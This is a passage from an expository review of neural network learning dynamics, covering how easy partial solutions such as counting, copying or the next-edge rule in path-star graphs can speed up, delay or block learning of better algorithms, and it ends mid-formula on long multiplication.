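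In classification, early alignment can combine with gradient starvation. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, found that neurons that start close to a useful direction grow exponentially faster than the rest. As these neurons reduce the loss, they also shrink the gradient that the slower neurons learn from. Pinson uses this to explain why deleting many neurons after training often does little harm. If the fast-growing neurons solve only part of the task, the same process could leave too few neurons to learn the rest.

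### Staircases

Partial solutions can also save a great deal of time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, consider inputs with d coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and a target that depends on only a few of them. The network doesn't know which. Compare the targets

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃

Both depend on the same three coordinates. The sum on the left is called a staircase because each term adds one variable to the previous term.

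Leap complexity measures the size of the steps. Put the terms of the target in some order and count how many new variables each one introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts, in whichever order makes that largest count smallest. The staircase has a leap of 1, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step needs

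d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps

and a total computing time of d^max(leap, 2), since each step has to process d inputs. For d = 100 this gives:

| Target | Leap | Steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| x₄ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |

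The difference comes from how strong the signal is at the start. Each starting weight is about 1/√d in size. For x₁x₂x₃, the gradient towards using x₁ is proportional to the product of the weights on x₂ and x₃, which is about 1/d, or 0.01 when d = 100. The noise from a single example is about 1, and averaging over n examples reduces it to 1/√n, so the signal takes about 10,000 examples to stand out. In the staircase, the term x₁ gives a strong signal immediately. Once the weight on x₁ has grown, x₁x₂ gives a strong signal for x₂, and then x₁x₂x₃ gives one for x₃. The lower terms are partial solutions that help the network find the relevant variables.

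Abbe and colleagues observed this in a simulation with 100 inputs and a target whose four terms had 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each term including all the variables of the previous one. The network learned the terms in order, with a plateau before each new one. It took roughly d steps to learn the first term, d³ for each of the next two and d⁴ for the last, consistent with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

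The general formula is still a conjecture. The proof covers a class of targets with Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with the weights kept within bounds. An earlier paper by Abbe and colleagues showed that a staircase takes on the order of d steps to learn and that a single product of four variables takes more.

The product x₁x₂x₃ has no simpler terms to learn first, yet training on it still begins with a long plateau. So a plateau alone doesn't show that an easy solution is delaying learning. The comparison with the staircase shows that adding easier terms to the target can make the hard term easier to learn. Because it changes the target, it differs from a removal experiment on a fixed task.

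### Shared parts and occupied parts

A partial solution can be a stepping stone when the full solution reuses its components. Learning x₁ first helps a network learn x₁x₂x₃, because detecting that product requires the weight on x₁, while learning x₄ first doesn't help because x₄ isn't part of the product.

To help the network learn a better solution, a partial solution has to share components with the better one and also leave the network free to add what is missing. The flat line through the three points uses the same neurons that the V needs, but it leaves all of them pointing in a direction from which no small change leads to the V.

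The trigram task has some of both. The bigram predictor supplies one of the two copying heads that the trigram predictor needs. But in Varre and colleagues' experiment, both heads had learned to copy the latest symbol, so one of them had to switch to a different symbol. The unigram predictor needs no copying head, so learning it does little to help a network learn the bigram predictor. That fits the Markov-chain experiments of Edelman and colleagues, in which networks learned faster when symbol counts carried no information.

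A partial solution that shares no components with the intended algorithm can be harmless, like the strong pattern in the linear network. It does harm if it removes the learning signal, as a shortcut does when it correctly classifies the same examples as the core feature. No single theorem covers all these cases, and researchers usually can't list the components of a large language model's intended algorithm in advance.

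### Whether the optimiser changes the order

Most of this theory assumes plain gradient descent, but large models usually train with other optimisers. Adam, long the standard choice, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Plateaus can still occur with Adam, which Varre and colleagues used in the experiment where the network paused at the bigram stage.

Idealised Muon changes the order more radically. It learns weak and strong patterns at the same speed, so a two-layer linear network learns a pattern of strength λ in time proportional to √λ and finishes the weak patterns first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* proves that idealised Muon also learns all the heads of a simplified attention layer together, whereas gradient descent learns them one by one.

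Whether this helps depends on which feature is stronger. The same paper trained networks on handwritten digits where the position of one bright pixel also identified the digit. With a moderately bright pixel, stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon or Adam and reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better than stochastic gradient descent.

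Skipping the simple stages can also keep a network from learning what different parts of a task have in common. *To Use or not to Use Muon* trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and tested them on steps of −2. The transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent did almost as well on −2 as on 2. The one trained with Muon did poorly on −2, although it had learned the training steps. In another task, a linear network was trained to translate between seven input sources and seven output domains on only 14 of the 49 pairings. It generalised to the other 35 when trained with stochastic gradient descent, but memorised the 14 when trained with idealised Muon.

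Jacobs and Burkholz argue that small batches can restore the old order of learning. Idealised Muon keeps the sign of each component's gradient and discards its size. Suppose two components have gradients of 0.1 and 0.3. Without noise, both get a full-sized update. If the batch adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign is often wrong, and the average update is 8% of full size for the first and 24% for the second. The average update is again nearly proportional to the gradient, so the stronger pattern grows faster.

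In experiments on a linear network, full-batch Muon learned the patterns in parallel and small-batch Muon learned them in sequence. For two layers, the theory predicts a weaker separation than the experiments showed, possibly because it treats the noise as equally strong in every direction. The evidence from larger models is indirect because it comes from the effective rank of the finished weights, roughly the number of independent directions they use, and not from the order in which the models learned. In a vision transformer, the effective rank of the attention weights rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%.

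Small batches don't always restore the benefits of learning in sequence, either. The idealised Muon that memorised its pairings also trained on batches. *To Use or not to Use Muon* reports that, on the counting task, feeding Muon the data in a planned order did not help, but making it learn the weights in a set order did.

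## Small models that pass through simpler strategies

A partial solution can help or hinder the learning of the intended algorithm, depending on what the two have in common. Researchers can work that out only when they know both, as they often do for small networks trained on artificial tasks, where they can list the likely strategies in advance. They can then remove a strategy, give the network part of the answer, or change the order of the examples, and see whether the network learns the better algorithm sooner.

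### Guessing, counting and matching

The Markov-chain task of Edelman and colleagues has three natural strategies. Suppose the sequence so far is

A B A B A A B A B A

and the network has to predict the next symbol.

| Strategy | What it uses | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Unigram | How often each symbol has appeared (six A, four B) | 60% | 40% |
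| Bigram | What has followed A so far (one A, four B) | 29% | 71% |

The bigram row adds one to the count of each transition, so the probability of B is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2). This is the best estimate because Edelman and colleagues generated their chains with every set of transition probabilities equally likely. The unigram strategy gives the wrong symbol the higher probability here, but over many chains it predicts better than the uniform guess.

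Two-layer transformers went through the strategies in this order, and the loss dropped quickly before the unigram plateau and again after it. Ten runs with different random seeds were similar. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, a larger network passed through a fourth, trigram stage. A one-layer transformer never progressed beyond counting, even with eight times as much training. It probably failed because the matching algorithm uses two layers, not because counting is easy.

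In the removal experiment on this task, networks learned faster from chains that made counting useless, but those chains were also more regular, which could itself explain the speedup. The chains still varied somewhat, because the probabilities of leaving the two symbols could differ by up to about 0.2. This makes regularity a less convincing explanation but does not rule it out.

### How counting could slow down matching

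Edelman and colleagues also calculated the first training steps of a simplified model, and the result suggests how the easy rule might interfere. The model has weights v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, where v₁ controls how strongly each position records its own symbol, v₂ does the same for the symbol one place back, and later weights do so for symbols further back. A separate table sets how strongly each pair of symbols matches. To predict with bigrams, the model needs only v₂ and a table in which each symbol matches only itself. To predict with unigrams, it needs only v₁ and a table in which every symbol matches all symbols.

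All the weights in the list start out equal, and so do all the entries in the table. With two symbols, the first training step already improves the table, because the entries that match a symbol with itself grow about four times as fast as the others. The list gets much less useful guidance. For a sequence of length t, the main part of the push on vⱼ is proportional to

(t − j + 1)(t − j + 2)/2

which is largest for v₁, the wrong weight. At t = 100, v₁ gets a push 2% stronger than v₂. The weight v₂ pulls ahead only in the second step, once the table has begun to match each symbol with itself.

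If the table learns slowly, the first layer drifts towards the current symbol while the table still matches every symbol with every other, which produces the unigram strategy. When the chains make counting symbols useless, the large push towards v₁ disappears from the calculation. The easy rule therefore interferes by steering the first layer to the wrong position. This differs from gradient starvation because the network is still making large errors.

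When Edelman and colleagues trained the simplified model in full, it spent little or no time at the unigram stage, although it can represent that strategy. An easy rule therefore doesn't guarantee a plateau, and the relative learning speed of the two layers also seems to matter. The calculation predicts that v₄, v₆ and the other even-numbered weights will grow along with v₂, although they don't help with the task. The first layer of the real transformers showed the same alternating pattern shortly before the second drop in the loss, which is part of the evidence that full transformers work the same way.

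In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) made the bigram strategy, which relies on transition counts, easier to learn without making symbol counts useless. They changed each token to record the latest transition as well as the current symbol, so the network could count transitions without first learning to look one place back. An early stage that relied on symbol counts then disappeared. That stage therefore isn't a necessary step towards the bigram strategy, but the experiment doesn't show whether it normally delays learning that strategy.

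### A plateau where the easy part may be harmless

The moving-window-sum task of Gopalani and Hu has 16 input numbers, x₁ to x₁₆, and 16 outputs:

y₁ = x₁, and yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17 for the rest

If the inputs begin 3, 9, 15, the outputs begin 3, 12, 7. The plateau lasts from about step 50 to step 150, and during it the network gets little right beyond the first number, which it copies.

Gopalani and Hu shortened this plateau by strengthening the attention at the correct positions. They eliminated it by taking the embeddings and attention weights from a trained network, freezing them, and training everything else from scratch. The plateau remained when they instead supplied the trained MLP, which processes each position separately after attention has gathered the inputs. Supplying trained embeddings and output weights didn't help either. The slow part is learning which positions to attend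 to, even when the network already has the weights for the later arithmetic.

Copying may simply be what the network can do while its attention is still forming. There is also reason to expect copying to be harmless, since the loss scores each output separately and getting the first one right doesn't reduce the errors on the other fifteen. In the Markov-chain task, by contrast, counting and matching are competing ways to predict the same symbol. Copying could still interfere through the weights that all the outputs share. Gopalani and Hu didn't test this by training a network without the copied number, for example by leaving the first output unscored.

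The network's early tendency to repeat outputs could be another cause of the plateau. Within about 50 steps, around 80% of its outputs equalled the next one. Its internal activity at different output positions was almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means exactly parallel. Repetition is easy to learn. When the correct answer was the first number repeated 16 times, the loss fell without a plateau.

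But the repetition looks more like a result of poor attention than a cause of it. The similarity appeared only after the attention layer, and multiplying the attention at the correct positions by ten from the start cut the similarity's peak to about 0.6. A network that hasn't learned which positions to attend to may be feeding nearly the same mixture of inputs to every output.

Large language models go through something similar. In the last layer of several Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600.

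In some of Gopalani and Hu's other tasks, the partial solutions look more useful. When the network had to rearrange a list in a given order, it first learned to output the right numbers in the wrong order. The finished algorithm also has to copy those numbers, so this stage could well help the network learn it. In multi-digit addition, the network first learned to predict the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1.

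### Two strategies that share a layer

A partial solution can help a network learn the intended algorithm, then replace that algorithm later in training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer that learned to label handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labeled characters, followed by a third from the same class as one of them, which the network had to label. Each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training.

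The network can solve this in two ways. It can find the earlier character that matches the third one and copy its label. This is called in-context learning, and it also works when the network has never seen those characters paired with those labels. Or it can memorise which label belongs to each class and pick that label from the two shown. Memorising is a partial solution if trainers want an algorithm that works on new pairings.

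Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in a sequence to see which strategy the network was using. In-context learning then gives the swapped label, and memorising gives the old one. The network first relied on in-context learning, the more general algorithm, then on a mixture of both strategies between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and finally on memorising.

Both strategies use the same second layer, which attends to one of the two labels and copies it to the output. They differ in the first layer, where each label's position attends to the character before it for in-context learning and to itself for memorising. Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network. This hardly changed the behaviour of versions from after the initial flat stretch, so the switch between strategies had happened in the first layer.

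The researchers then removed memorising as an option by shuffling the labels from one sequence to the next. The network got stuck on a long plateau, whereas in-context learning should have appeared sooner if the two strategies only competed. The network learned quickly when given the second layer of a trained network that relied on memorising. So memorising had helped to build a layer that in-context learning also needed.

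The donor network had used in-context learning earlier in its own training, so its second layer might have been left over from that. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network on sequences that only memorising could solve, and borrowed its second layer at different times. The borrowed layer still helped if they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before that it had probably not developed enough, and after that it was probably too specialised.

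Singh and colleagues also tested what happens when the network learns the slower strategy, memorising, too soon. If they moved the network early to the ordinary data, where both strategies work, in-context learning appeared for a while and then faded, but if they moved it after memorising had fully formed, in-context learning never appeared. This fits the definition of blocking, at least for the training lengths they tried. Gradient starvation could explain it, since a network that already labels nearly everything correctly has little left to learn from. They also cite earlier work by Chan and colleagues (2022), who found many datasets on which memorising developed quickly and in-context learning never did.

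A small mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall. Its loss is

(L₁ + μ)·L₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

where L₁ is the error of in-context learning and L₂ the error of memorising. In-context learning is built from three vectors, a, b and c, and memorising from d, b and c. Learning b and c therefore helps both. The last term penalises the model for having a and d at once, which represents the competition for the first layer. The vector d is longer than a and takes more time to learn, so in-context learning gets ahead. But if μ is above zero, in-context learning can't bring the loss down to zero by itself. Memorising can, and as d grows, a shrinks back to nothing.

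If μ is zero, the faster strategy stays. Singh and colleagues used this to look for data on which in-context learning would last. In the original task, the matching characters were usually different drawings from the same class, so the match was inexact. When the researchers used the same drawing for both characters, in-context learning appeared and persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

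Park and colleagues found a similar reversal with Markov chains. They drew all the training sequences from a fixed set of chains, so a network could memorise the chains and work out which of them a sequence resembled. This strategy predicts the training chains better than counting transitions in the sequence, but it does badly on new chains. With 64 training chains, the network learned to count transitions, then slowly went back to relying on the memorised chains. This made its predictions on new chains worse, while its loss on the training chains kept falling.

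A network four times as wide needed 1,024 chains before the general algorithm appeared, 16 times as many as the smaller network needed. The wider network should be able to represent that algorithm just as well. Park and colleagues infer that it memorises faster, which gives the general algorithm less chance to replace memorisation. With only two symbols, memorising was so easy that the general algorithm almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. These results look like blocking, and they mean that a larger network can need more varied data to learn the same algorithm.

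### Suppressing grammar in a language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran a suppression experiment on real text. They trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on books and Wikipedia. During training, some of its attention heads suddenly begin to focus on grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

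To find out what this syntactic attention contributes, they changed the loss to

L + λ·Σγ

where L is the usual loss and Σγ adds up the attention between grammatically linked words. A positive λ penalises that attention and a negative λ rewards it.

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability never came and the model ended up worse than an ordinary one, so the model needs syntactic attention for grammar. But its loss began to fall sharply sooner than usual, at around step 6,000, which they took as a sign of an alternative strategy that syntactic attention normally inhibits. Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training helped early on, but that model also ended up worse than an ordinary one.

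Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps worked best. The model then did better than an ordinary one, even well after both had developed syntactic attention and grammatical ability. With more training, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This is consistent with a delay, because early suppression sped up learning without clearly changing the final performance.

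If the penalty suppressed syntactic attention until after the alternative strategy had appeared, the model had lasting trouble developing syntactic attention. The results were worst when Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty while the alternative strategy was taking over. Suppressing one early strategy can therefore let another develop and block the first.

It is less clear why the brief suppression helped. The suppression ended before syntactic attention would normally have become prominent, so it can only have affected the early development of that strategy. Chen and colleagues also inferred the competition from the timing of changes in the loss, which is weaker evidence than the shared layer that Singh and colleagues could transplant between networks.

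### Learning the average answer first

Some networks begin with an even simpler strategy, giving the same answer to every input. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied the constant answer with the lowest loss. With squared error, this is the average of the targets. If 30% of the pictures in a dataset show cats, the network starts by outputting about 0.3 for every picture. They found this tendency in linear networks, image networks, and people who spent three days learning which plants went with which planets.

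One cause is the bias term, which adds the same amount to the output or to a hidden unit for every input. Rubruck and colleagues prove that in linear networks with bias terms, and data with enough symmetry, the constant pattern is the strongest, so the networks learn it first. Without bias terms, the linear networks skipped this stage. Image networks without bias terms still went through it, because pictures of different things have a lot in common. The stage disappeared when the researchers also placed each class of digit in a separate part of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped.

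They did not measure whether the constant answer delays the rest of learning. The equations for their linear networks suggest that it doesn't. Each pattern is learned along its own curve, and in their task a bias term strengthens only the constant pattern, so the others should take equally long to learn with or without the bias term.

Networks with ReLU neurons can get permanently stuck at this kind of partial solution, though it is harmless in another network. The network of Boursier and Flammarion got stuck on the flat line at 0.7, which is the average of its three targets, 1, 0.1 and 1.

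### Teaching the rule before the exceptions

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, found that learning an easy rule more firmly at first can be associated with better learning later. They asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern. One of these features was enough to classify six of the bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions.

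Each person had 240 trials with feedback, and the researchers trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of bugs. Some learners saw rule-following bugs first and then a growing share of exceptions. Others saw a constant mix, or began with many exceptions that were gradually phased out. Every learner saw each bug equally often overall.

| Order of examples | People who learned the exceptions | Networks that learned the exceptions | People who used only the rule | Networks that used only the rule |
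|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions phased in | 65% | 51% | 22% | 19% |
| Constant mix | 44% | 41% | 30% | 40% |
| Exceptions phased out | 19% | 29% | 57% | 58% |

(The remaining learners followed some other strategy or answered at random.)

With the constant mix, every network at first did worse than chance on the exceptions, because the rule gives the wrong answer for them. Five of these 63 networks never reached 60% accuracy on the exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues describe some networks as trapped by the rule, but training lasted only 240 trials, so the rule might only have delayed their learning of the exceptions.

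Phasing the exceptions in made this early dip deeper. Accuracy on the exceptions fell to about 22% on average, then rose above the level networks reached with the constant mix. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the noise inside the networks to match the human learning curves, but phasing the exceptions in helped in 34 of the 35 combinations they tried.

Learners who had the exceptions phased in had also seen many of them just before the test. To check whether this explained the result, Rubruck and colleagues gave every network the same extra block of mixed examples at the end. The advantage on the exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The harm from phasing the exceptions out disappeared, so it probably came from forgetting.

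This doesn't show that learning the rule early is what helped. By the last block, half of the examples were exceptions, so the rule was right only half the time, no better than guessing. Phasing in the exceptions therefore teaches the rule thoroughly and later makes it useless. The second effect is close to what Edelman and colleagues achieved by training on chains that made counting useless, and it could account for most of the benefit.

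A second experiment tested how earlier training on a simple task affects later learning. Before the main task, some networks learned to classify a different set of bugs by one feature, and others learned a rule that combined two. After the one-feature task, the hidden layer's responses varied along essentially one dimension, compared with about three after the two-feature task. When trained on a constant mix in the main task, the networks with one-feature training ended with 70.8% accuracy on the exceptions, compared with 73.8% for the others. The difference is small, and the comparison doesn't show whether the one-feature task hurt or the two-feature task helped.

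Phasing in the exceptions raised test accuracy on them by 5.1 points after one-feature training and by only 1.8 points after two-feature training. When Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer from the start and trained only the output weights, both groups gained about 11 points. The difference therefore seems to come from how the earlier task changed the hidden layer. If that layer hardly responds to a feature, the weights that would use the feature get little gradient, so the network is slow to recover it.

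Another 1,027 people showed a similar pattern. Phasing in the exceptions raised the share using the full strategy by the end of training from 42% to 79% among those who had first learned the one-feature rule, and from 51% to 73% among those who had started with the two-feature rule.

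## Algorithmic tasks that ordinary training fails to learn

The small transformers that began by counting symbols or copying the first number in a list usually learned a better algorithm later. On some other tasks, a transformer learns an easy rule early and then stops improving, although it can represent a complete solution. The best-studied cases are finding a path through a graph and multiplying long numbers. Researchers agree that ordinary training fails on the original versions of both tasks, but they disagree about whether the easy rule causes the failure.

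### One hard choice and many easy ones

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a path-finding task that contains a single hard choice. Each graph is a "path-star", in which several branches leave a start node and never meet again. Suppose the start is node 12 and the two branches are

12 → 7 → 31 → 5 and 12 → 40 → 18 → 26

The model reads the edges in random order, for example

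31→5, 12→40, 7→31, 18→26, 12→7, 40→18

and then the start, 12, and a goal, 26. It has to output the path 12, 40, 18, 26. The simplest method is to work backwards. Only one edge leads into 26, and it comes from 18. Only one leads into 18, and it comes from 40. The node numbers change from graph to graph, so the model can't just remember which node follows which.

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, which means predicting each token from the correct earlier tokens. When the model has to predict the node after 40, the 40 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the edge that starts at 40 and copy the other end. This next-edge rule fails only at the first step of the path, because two edges leave the start node, 12, and choosing the right one requires a search. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the rule the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was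 responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a Mamba model (a recurrent network) from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model. Each model saw 200,000 graphs, and the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. On graphs with up to ten branches, the models learned to get every training path right, but their accuracy on new graphs stayed within two percentage points of 1/d, the score for picking one of the d branches at random and following it correctly. To rule out grokking, Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the models that needed less compute for as many as 500 passes through the data. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports chance-level accuracy, and attributes the perfect training scores to the models memorising the node after the start.

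The models had learned the next-edge rule. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbour of the start as the first step, the models followed that branch to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

### Three ways to take the easy rule away

Bachmann and Nagarajan changed the training in three ways. They hid the earlier nodes of the answer behind a dummy symbol, so that the model could not apply the next-edge rule. They reversed the answer, so that the model started at the goal and worked back to the start. They also shortened the answer to the node after the start. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large in each case.

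| Branches | Nodes per path | Chance | Ordinary training | Earlier nodes hidden | Path reversed | Only the node after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 10.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% | 4.5% |

Reversing the path made the task easy, because the model could then find each node from the previous one with a single look-up. This shows that the model can do the look-ups. But reversing the path also removes the need to search, so the result doesn't show whether the easy rule had prevented the model from learning to search.

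Hiding the earlier nodes is closer to a proper removal experiment. GPT-2 Large learned to work out the whole path before writing the first node, at least on short paths with up to ten branches. It learned the later nodes first, which suggests it worked backwards from the goal. Of the models trained from scratch, the small transformer solved only the easiest graphs and the Mamba model solved none. In most cases, they couldn't fit even the training data.

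The last column is the most informative because it shows that training on the hard node alone didn't help at all. If the next-edge rule drew the weights towards a bad solution, this training should have avoided it. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, independently found the same with ten times as many training graphs. None of the 11 runs at each size from two to five branches succeeded, either on the whole path or on the hard node alone.

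Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that the easy rule interferes with learning by removing useful training signal. The model could have learned to search from the later nodes of the path, but once the rule predicts them, they no longer provide signal for learning anything else. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the hard node still has a large error, but that error doesn't indicate how to search.

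### Why one node might be too little to learn from

They also argue that learning the search from a single node could take exponential time. Suppose the search takes l steps, and at each step the network must choose the right operation from a set C. One candidate might be "find this node in the list and output the token two places before it", and others might use a different distance. If any of the choices is wrong, the final answer is arbitrary. The loss then gives no credit for a partly correct search, so the network has to try something like

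|C|^l

combinations. With ten candidates and four steps, that is 10,000, and every further step multiplies it by ten.

The argument assumes that each operation has a discrete output, that one mistake ruins the answer, and that the network has no head start from earlier training and doesn't treat the steps as alike. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the argument can fail without these assumptions or if the network can search in parallel, and they say that they have no formal proof. In the path-star task every step is the same operation, so a learner that assumed this would need only about |C| attempts. An ordinary transformer has no built-in reason to repeat the same operation, because each layer has separate weights.

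Path length is a bigger problem for this explanation. On a path of five nodes, the search from the goal back to the hard node takes only three look-ups. If each look-up had ten candidates, there would be only 1,000 combinations, which seems too few to prevent a model trained repeatedly on 200,000 graphs from learning the task.

Comparing the path-star task with parity may help explain why it is hard. Parity asks whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and transformers find it very hard to learn. If the zeros and ones are written as +1 and −1, parity is a product such as x₁x₂x₃, the target without a staircase. Frydenlund's later work cites a proof by Hu and colleagues that parity can be written as a path-star task with only the hard node as its answer, so the general task is at least as hard as parity. But Frydenlund found little experimental support for a related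 idea, that the task is hard because the answer depends so heavily on a single input token. He still regards the cause as an open question.

### Keeping the easy rule and learning anyway

Bachmann and Nagarajan thought the failure meant that next-token prediction might be inadequate for tasks that need planning. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, replied that small changes to the task let a standard model learn it. The experiments used eight-layer decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right kind behind most language models. Each model trained on 100 million freshly generated examples, so it couldn't memorise them. The graphs had two to five branches, each with 5 to 15 nodes, including the start. A run counted as a success if the model got more than 95% of complete paths right, and most experiments had five runs per graph size with different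 random seeds.

Frydenlund also put the start and goal before the list of edges and used only as many node numbers as the graph needed. The models still failed, even on a graph with nine nodes.

Models could learn the task on small graphs when the goal in the training examples was a random node on the correct branch instead of always the last one. At test time, the goal was still the last node. Training on paths of different lengths also worked. With either change, the model still sees the correct earlier nodes and can use the next-edge rule to copy the next one from the list, so the task can be learned without blocking that rule.

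Frydenlund argues that these changes help because they break the search into smaller tasks. In the example above, if the goal is 18 instead of 26, one look-up is enough to find that the path begins with 40. A model that can do one look-up has less to learn before it can do two. The original task has no short searches because it always places the goal at the same distance.

Hiding some of the earlier nodes has a similar effect. If the model must predict 18 without seeing 40, it can work back one step from 26. Training a model to rank all the upcoming nodes in order also worked for the same reason, since the model had to find nodes it couldn't reach with one look-up. In another experiment, models trained on branches with side branches learned to solve plain path-stars, although direct training on path-stars had failed.

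In one of the failures, the model had to list each branch's first node together with its last node before giving the path. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could identify the first nodes and put them in numerical order, but they couldn't match them to the right last nodes. Matching them involves no choice between branches, so the hard part seems to be following a chain of edges internally, without writing down the nodes in between, rather than planning itself.

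The order of the edges also affects learning. A decoder can pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so it needs different ways to connect two edges depending on which comes first. When Frydenlund listed each branch's edges in order, while still mixing them with edges from other branches, models learned the task on small graphs without any other help.

With every method, runs stopped succeeding as the number of branches or the length of the paths grew. The random-goal method also depended on the rest of the set-up. With a fixed dataset, 100 node numbers and the goal after the edges, as in the original task, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. This may be why Hu and colleagues reported that the same idea didn't work. So Frydenlund refuted the claim that standard training can't learn the task, but standard training may still learn such tasks inefficiently.

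### Predicting one node further ahead

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for transformers trained on star graphs with two branches of five nodes. Ordinary models stayed at 50% accuracy, however many graphs they were trained on. A model with one extra output, which predicted the node after next, reached 100% with 500,000 graphs. During training, this model still received the correct earlier nodes, so its main output could use the next-edge rule. But from the start node, the extra output had to find a node one step closer to the goal, which takes a shorter search.

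Huang and colleagues also built a task without the easy next-edge rule. It uses a tree in which the correct path forks at every node before the goal, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Ordinary training made progress on this task, and accuracy rose with more data or a larger model. This is only partial evidence that the easy rule had been blocking learning, because the tree also adds forks close to the goal, where a short search is enough. These easier cases could help the model learn longer searches. In most settings the models with extra outputs still did better, particularly when data or model size was limited, so the extra outputs must help here in some way other than by discouraging the easy rule.

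Huang and colleagues prove how the extra output helps in a simplified two-layer transformer with paths of three nodes. This output gives the first layer its own training signal, from which that layer learns to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to find the node that leads to the goal. In ordinary training, the signals for the two layers are entangled, which makes the right pattern hard to find. The sub-n-gram plateaus had a similar cause, since copying the earlier symbol and reading that copy were each useless without the other.

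Extra outputs also help on some harder problems. On a standard logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On a number puzzle, it raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. But *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several objectives of this kind made models trained on stories worse at predicting the next token.

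### Whether this is blocking

GPT-2 Large fits the definition of blocking on short paths with two to ten branches. It never learned to search with ordinary training, but it did learn when the earlier nodes were hidden. Hiding them left the easy rule with nothing to look up, and it also made predicting the later nodes a shorter search. Grouping the experiments by which of these changes they made separates the two effects.

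| | Next-edge rule available | Next-edge rule unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| No shorter searches to learn from | Fails: ordinary training | Fails: only the node after the start |
| Shorter searches to learn from | Succeeds on small graphs: random goals or mixed lengths | Succeeds on some graphs: earlier nodes hidden |

The table gives only a rough comparison because the experiments used different models and different amounts of data. Still, success seems to depend on whether the training data includes shorter searches, not on whether the easy rule is available. The rule matters indirectly, because predicting the later nodes of a path would normally require shorter searches, but teacher forcing lets the model predict them by copying. Just deleting these easy tokens would not help. It would be better to make some of them require a search, or to add easier searches elsewhere.

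Learning the next-edge rule may also do some direct harm, for example by occupying attention heads that the search needs. Frydenlund raises this possibility but doesn't resolve it. A direct test would compare how quickly models learn from the same short searches with and without the rule.

### Multiplication with the working removed

In multiplication, the easy part is the outer digits of the product. The small transformer of Bai and colleagues learned these but never learned most of the middle ones. To see why the middle is harder, number the columns of a long multiplication from the right, starting at 0. The running total for column k is

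(sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

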